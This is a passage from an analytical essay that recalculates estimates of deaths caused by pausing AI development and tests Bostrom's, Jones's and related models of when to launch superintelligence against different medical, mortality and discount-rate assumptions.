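Narrow tools can also be dangerous. An AI that can design vaccines might also help someone design a deadlier virus. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques are so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought attempts to keep military science separate from open science worked for perhaps five years at most. Clancy replies that a few years could still be very valuable if transformative AI is close.

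Even without a perfect separation, governments could reduce the harm from a pause by letting companies keep using existing general models for medicine while banning the training of stronger ones. That would preserve today's benefits, and researchers would continue to find better ways to use those models. But it wouldn't provide the AI scientists that Amodei's compressed century depends on.

### Recalculating an estimate of 680 million deaths

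A reply under one of Barnett's online posts estimates that a ten-year pause in AI would kill about 680 million people. It starts from projections in which annual deaths rise from 63 million to 74 million by 2035, takes 68 million as a rough average, and multiplies by ten. It assumes that medical progress from AI would have prevented all of those deaths.

The estimate of 680 million counts people who die during the pause, but it should count those who die in the ten years before the delayed cures arrive, because they are the people earlier cures would have saved. If AI would have prevented nearly all deaths from 2035 onwards and the pause moved that to 2045, the total would be about 800 million, so the estimate is too low in this respect.

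The assumption that AI would save everyone matters more. The table applies the reply's figure of 68 million deaths a year to three scenarios for the future of medicine.

| | Aging defeated | Middle timeline | Slow timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in annual deaths | 62 million | 34 million | 8 million |
| Slack | None | 2 years | 4 years |
| Share supplied on time by narrow AI | None | A quarter | Half |
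| Extra deaths from a ten-year pause | 620 million | 200 million | 25 million |
| Life-years lost | 870 billion | 13 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Average loss per living person | 106 years | 1.5 years | 2 months |

*The slack and narrow-AI figures are illustrative. The first column uses Bostrom's final hazard and counts 1,400 life-years for each death. In the other columns, the death counts stop around the time when annual deaths are lowest, and the life-years come from the formula based on births.*

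The size of the fall in deaths explains most of the difference. Even with no slack and no help from narrow AI, there would be only 340 million extra deaths on the middle timeline and about 80 million on the slow one. Slack and narrow AI then reduce the middle figure by two-fifths and the slow one by more than two-thirds.

The first column has about 25 times as many extra deaths as the last but more than 600 times as many lost life-years, because each person saved from aging could expect to live for centuries. The 680 million figure therefore depends mainly on a prediction that AI will defeat aging.

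## How the case for or against delay changes with the medical assumptions

Even a delay that led to tens of millions of deaths could be worthwhile if it made a catastrophe much less likely. The break-even risk reduction is how much a year of delay must lower the probability of catastrophe to offset the harm the delay causes. Whether a reduction of two percentage points, say from 10% to 8%, is enough depends largely on how much longer people would live with AI-derived medicine.

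### Bostrom's basic model

In the simplest of his models, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He uses three quantities:

- **m0** is the annual mortality hazard without superintelligence. He sets it at 1 in 40, so that people have 40 years left on average. He gets 40 by subtracting the world's median age (a little over 30) from life expectancy at birth (about 73) and rounding down.
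- **m1** is the hazard after a successful launch, which he sets at 1 in 1,400.
- **P** is the probability that the launch kills everyone.

Launching gives people an average of (1 − P) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives them 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if:

P < 1 − m1 ÷ m0

With these numbers the limit is 97%, so assuming even longer lives could barely raise it. It falls sharply if people gain fewer years. Bostrom also considers a case in which medicine does not affect aging and people have 60 years left instead of 40, and there the limit is 33%. If AI added only three years, as in the slow timeline, the limit would be 7%.

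He can get a high limit even with modest medical gains by assuming that life after AI would also be better. In the 60-year case, the limit would rise from 33% to 67% if each year were twice as good as a year now, and to 93% if each were ten times as good. It therefore helps to check how much of a high limit comes from assuming a better quality of life.

### How much safer must a year of waiting make AI?

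In practice, developers can also wait and launch later. Suppose they wait a year. Each person then has a probability m0 of dying before a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − P, so waiting costs m0 × (1 − P) of the life they could expect after a success. In return, the launch becomes safer, and everyone gets one more year before facing the risk. If people would live 1,400 years after a success, that extra year is worth 1/1,400 of the prize, which is m1. Waiting therefore pays if:

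yearly fall in P > m0 × (1 − P) − m1

At a risk of 10%, the right-hand side is 2.2 percentage points. If people would have only 60 years left after a success, it falls to 0.6 points, because the extra year is then worth a sixtieth of what they would gain from success.

Bostrom calls safety progress moderate if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Starting from a risk of 10%, that would lower the risk by about one percentage point in the first year. This reduction is too small to justify waiting if AI would defeat aging. If AI would only add 20 years of life, it is more than enough, and the best plan would be to wait about four years.

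The table applies the same reasoning to other medical outcomes. The last column assumes that the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year.

| Medical outcome | Years left after AI | Risk limit | Break-even at 10% risk | Best wait from 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow timeline | 43 | 7% | None | 26 years |
| Middle timeline | 56 | 29% | 0.5 points | 12 years |
| 20 more years | 60 | 33% | 0.6 points | 11 years |
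| Life expectancy of 150 | 116 | 66% | 1.4 points | 4 years |
| Aging defeated | 1,400 | 97% | 2.2 points | 8 months |

*Undiscounted, with a hazard of 1 in 40 before launch and treatments that work immediately. The gains in the two timelines are for newborns, and most people alive today would gain less.*

In the first row, a 10% risk already exceeds the limit, so waiting is better even if it makes AI no safer. The same safety research can therefore support launching within months or waiting for decades, depending on how AI affects health.

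Bostrom tabulates the best wait for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress, assuming 1,400-year lives throughout. Fast progress favours a short wait because the risk soon becomes small, and very slow progress also favours launching early because waiting barely reduces the risk. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table gives a best wait of 14.3 years, but this is an error, since by his formula it should be 31.4.

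### Using real death rates

A yearly risk of death of 1 in 40 gives the right average of 40 years left to live, so it works well enough for comparing an immediate launch with no launch. But it puts too many deaths in the early years. Most people alive now are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now, whereas in the model 2.5% of the population dies in the first year, more than three times the real share.

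In a rich country, a 70-year-old's annual risk of dying is 2.5%. If a successful launch would immediately lower everyone's risk to that of a healthy 20-year-old, survivors of any age would have the same remaining life expectancy, and the break-even formula would work with each person's actual current risk.

| Person | Chance of dying this year | Break-even at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 0.08% | Almost none |
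| Aged 50 | 0.45% | 0.3 points |
| Aged 70 | 2.5% | 2.2 points |
| Aged 85 | 9.3% | 8.3 points |
| World average | 0.77% | 0.6 points |

*The figures by age use the rich-country death rates from earlier sections.*

For the world as a whole, a one-year delay would therefore need to cut the risk by only 0.6 points, rather than 2.2, to be worthwhile, even if AI would end aging on the day it launched. Moderate safety progress would be enough to justify waiting.

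In the model, 22% of people alive now would die during a ten-year delay, but UN projections imply only about 8%. If the risk today is 10% and ten years of work would remove it completely, launching now would give people 1,260 years of life on average. Waiting would give them about 1,100 years at the model's death rate and about 1,300 at the UN rate, so correcting the death rate makes waiting the better choice.

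With this correction, the best delay grows from eight months to about nine years if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. That matters for Bostrom's practical advice because he mostly favours short pauses. It matters less for people who are old or ill, whose risk of dying is at least as high as he assumes.

### What a rollout lag does

In the basic model, the hazard drops on the day of a successful launch. Trials, manufacturing and delivery would take years, however, and the formula can include them. If the hazard stays at m0 throughout the rollout lag and then falls to m1, the average time left after a successful launch is:

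(1 − S) ÷ m0 + S ÷ m1

S is the share of people who survive the lag. With a ten-year lag, S is 78%, so more than a fifth of people die before the treatments reach them, and the average falls from about 1,400 years to about 1,100. This lowers the risk limit only from 97% to 96%, because the survivors gain so much that the drop in the average barely affects the decision.

The lag before treatments arrive matters much more once later years count for less, because most of the centuries that the treatments add become nearly worthless. At a discount rate of 3%, the 40 years that people have left without superintelligence are worth about 18 years today, and the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth about 33.

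| Years left once treated | Discount rate | No lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | None | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| 1,400 | 3% | 44% | 31% | 21% |
| 60 | None | 33% | 28% | 23% |
| 60 | 3% | 15% | 9% | 6% |

*The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching, with a hazard of 1 in 40 until the treatments arrive.*

A defender of the 97% figure therefore has to assume both that AI will defeat aging and that centuries of life in the distant future count in full. The figures are also quite sensitive to the discount rate. With 1,400-year lives and a 20-year lag, the limit falls from 41% at a discount rate of 1.5% to 10% at a rate of 5%.

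The break-even risk reduction follows the same pattern. For 1,400-year lives and a current risk of 10%, it stays above two percentage points without discounting, whether the lag is zero or 20 years. At a 3% discount rate, it falls from 1.9 points with no lag to 1.2 with a ten-year lag and 0.6 with a 20-year lag. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from about two and a half years with no lag to six with a ten-year lag and ten with a 20-year lag.

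Bostrom's own tables, which have no lag, show that discounting alone can make a long delay the best plan. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best plan without discounting is to launch at once. With a 3% discount rate, it is to wait 29 years.

A higher discount rate can shorten the best wait if life after AI would be much better as well as longer. With a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 years to 12.5 if quality of life stays the same. If life after AI is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because an impatient person wants the better life soon.

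Quality of life might improve quickly even if medicine did not. A lag in drug approval therefore weakens an argument based on health much more than one based on wealth or leisure. The later models include both kinds of benefit, which makes it harder to tell how much their results depend on the medical forecasts.

### If death rates change before launch

Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly. If mortality changes sharply around that time, he thinks it is more likely to rise, because such systems might help people make new bioweapons or contribute to a major war. That is a reason to keep any pause short.

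He tests several possibilities in a more detailed model, where safety progress depends on whether researchers have the finished system to study. In one version, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year until then. Once the system exists, progress is very fast for a few months, fast for another year and then gradually slower. The table gives the best pause between building the system and deploying it.

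| Death rate during the pause | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (1 in 40) | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| Falls to 1 in 1,400 | 1.3 years | 6.1 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Doubles to 1 in 20 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

*The risks are for a launch today, before any further safety work. The discount rate is 3%.*

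A medical breakthrough before deployment makes the best pause several times as long in many cases, but the pause stays under seven years. Bostrom says it stays this short because most of the safety gains come early in the pause and a 3% discount rate matters far more than a hazard of 1 in 1,400. With a 1.5% discount rate, slower safety progress and a very high starting risk, the best pause is sometimes more than 40 years.

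The middle row also shows how much of the case for launching does not depend on medicine. People in that row already have the death rate that superintelligence was supposed to give them, so launching cannot lengthen their lives. Launching is still worthwhile because the model assumes that life afterward would be twice as good. That assumption alone gives a risk limit of 50% in the simple comparison between launching now and never launching.

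Some readers objected that the paper treats other routes to longer lives as a side case and never estimates how likely they are. Even a 20% chance that ordinary medicine will bring the hazard down to 1 in 1,400 in 30 years without superintelligence would raise people's average remaining life expectancy without a launch from 40 years to about 170. The undiscounted limit would then fall from 97% to 88%, and with a 50% chance it would fall to 74%. In a comment under the paper's web version, Bostrom appears to agree that progress in longevity medicine would justify a later launch, but he notes that it has been slow. He also suggests that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause late rather than early.

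*Full speed ahead!*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström, attacks the paper fiercely but accepts its medical premise. Häggström writes that, if superintelligence shared human goals, the prospects for radical life extension "do look excellent". His objections, that most people never agreed to such a gamble and that they care about more than their own lifespan, don't depend on the medicine. But he may be conceding too much, because if the gain were three years instead of 1,360, the paper's own formula would rule out an immediate launch at any risk above 7%.

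### Wealth, longer lives and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) starts with economic growth and adds medicine later. He supposes that AI raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He calculates the highest risk that a planner trying to maximise total welfare should accept.

The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, measured by a number called γ. When γ is close to 1, doubling people's income adds about the same to their welfare however rich they already are. When γ is 2 or 3, more income soon hardly helps.

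| γ | Growth only | Growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

*The highest acceptable risk of extinction.*

At the two higher values of γ, the medical gain accounts for most of the acceptable risk. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only to 7.1%, far less than halving mortality does. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction are measured in the same units because both change a person's chance of staying alive, whereas extra income is worth less and less to people who are already rich. He told SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, that the size of this effect was surprising.

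But his model assumes that everyone has a 1% chance of dying each year regardless of age, so halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Real death rates rise steeply with age, so halving them adds only about eight years. If AI raised life expectancy in his model from 100 years to 108, the limit on acceptable risk would be 8.5% with γ at 2 and 5.5% with γ at 3. Halving real death rates would therefore justify much less risk than his table suggests. Only treatments that slowed or reversed aging could produce the gain he assumes.

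When extra income no longer matters, his formula becomes the same as Bostrom's discounted one:

risk limit = 1 − (m1 + discount rate) ÷ (m0 + discount rate)

With a 1% discount rate and mortality falling from 1% to 0.5%, the limit is 25%. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, uses this calculation to explain why the limits for high values of γ are so close together. The calculation also explains much of the gap between Bostrom's and Jones's headline figures. Bostrom gets 97% by cutting mortality of 2.5% by a factor of 35 without discounting, while Jones halves mortality of 1% and discounts.

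A lower discount rate reduces the highest acceptable risk if mortality stays the same, but raises it if AI reduces mortality. In Jones's case of infinite consumption with γ at 2, a much lower rate reduces this limit from 7.1% to 3.1% with unchanged mortality, and raises it from 30% to 91% if mortality halves. Part of that rise comes from assuming a fixed birth rate, which makes the population grow faster when fewer people die. In his simpler case, with a fixed number of births each year, no discounting and no change in income, doubling the lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

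Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year without AI and assumes that a pause can make AI safer. In one case, ordinary growth shortens the best length of time to run a risky AI from 37 years to 15, because people would be getting richer anyway. The effect of a six-month pause that removes 5% or 10% of the annual risk ranges from a loss of about 0.4% of total welfare to a gain of 3.3%. The pause calculations leave out any fall in mortality, so they fit the assumption that AI will bring wealth but little new medicine. Adding a large medical gain would increase the welfare lost by pausing. A correction in August 2025 reported that some of the best pause lengths, originally listed as zero, should have been longer.

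A model that Damon Binder published in 2021 leaves out medicine. As Bostrom summarises it, Binder weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the risk that humanity dies out from some other cause while it waits. The model doesn't count individual deaths, so the 62 million people who die each year don't affect the timing. If the outside risk of extinction were 0.1% a year and safety work removed 10% of the AI risk each year, the best time to launch would be when the AI risk had fallen to about 1%. With the same safety progress, the best time in Bostrom's undiscounted model is when the AI risk has fallen to about 19%, because he counts every death and assumes that a successful launch would prevent nearly all of them.
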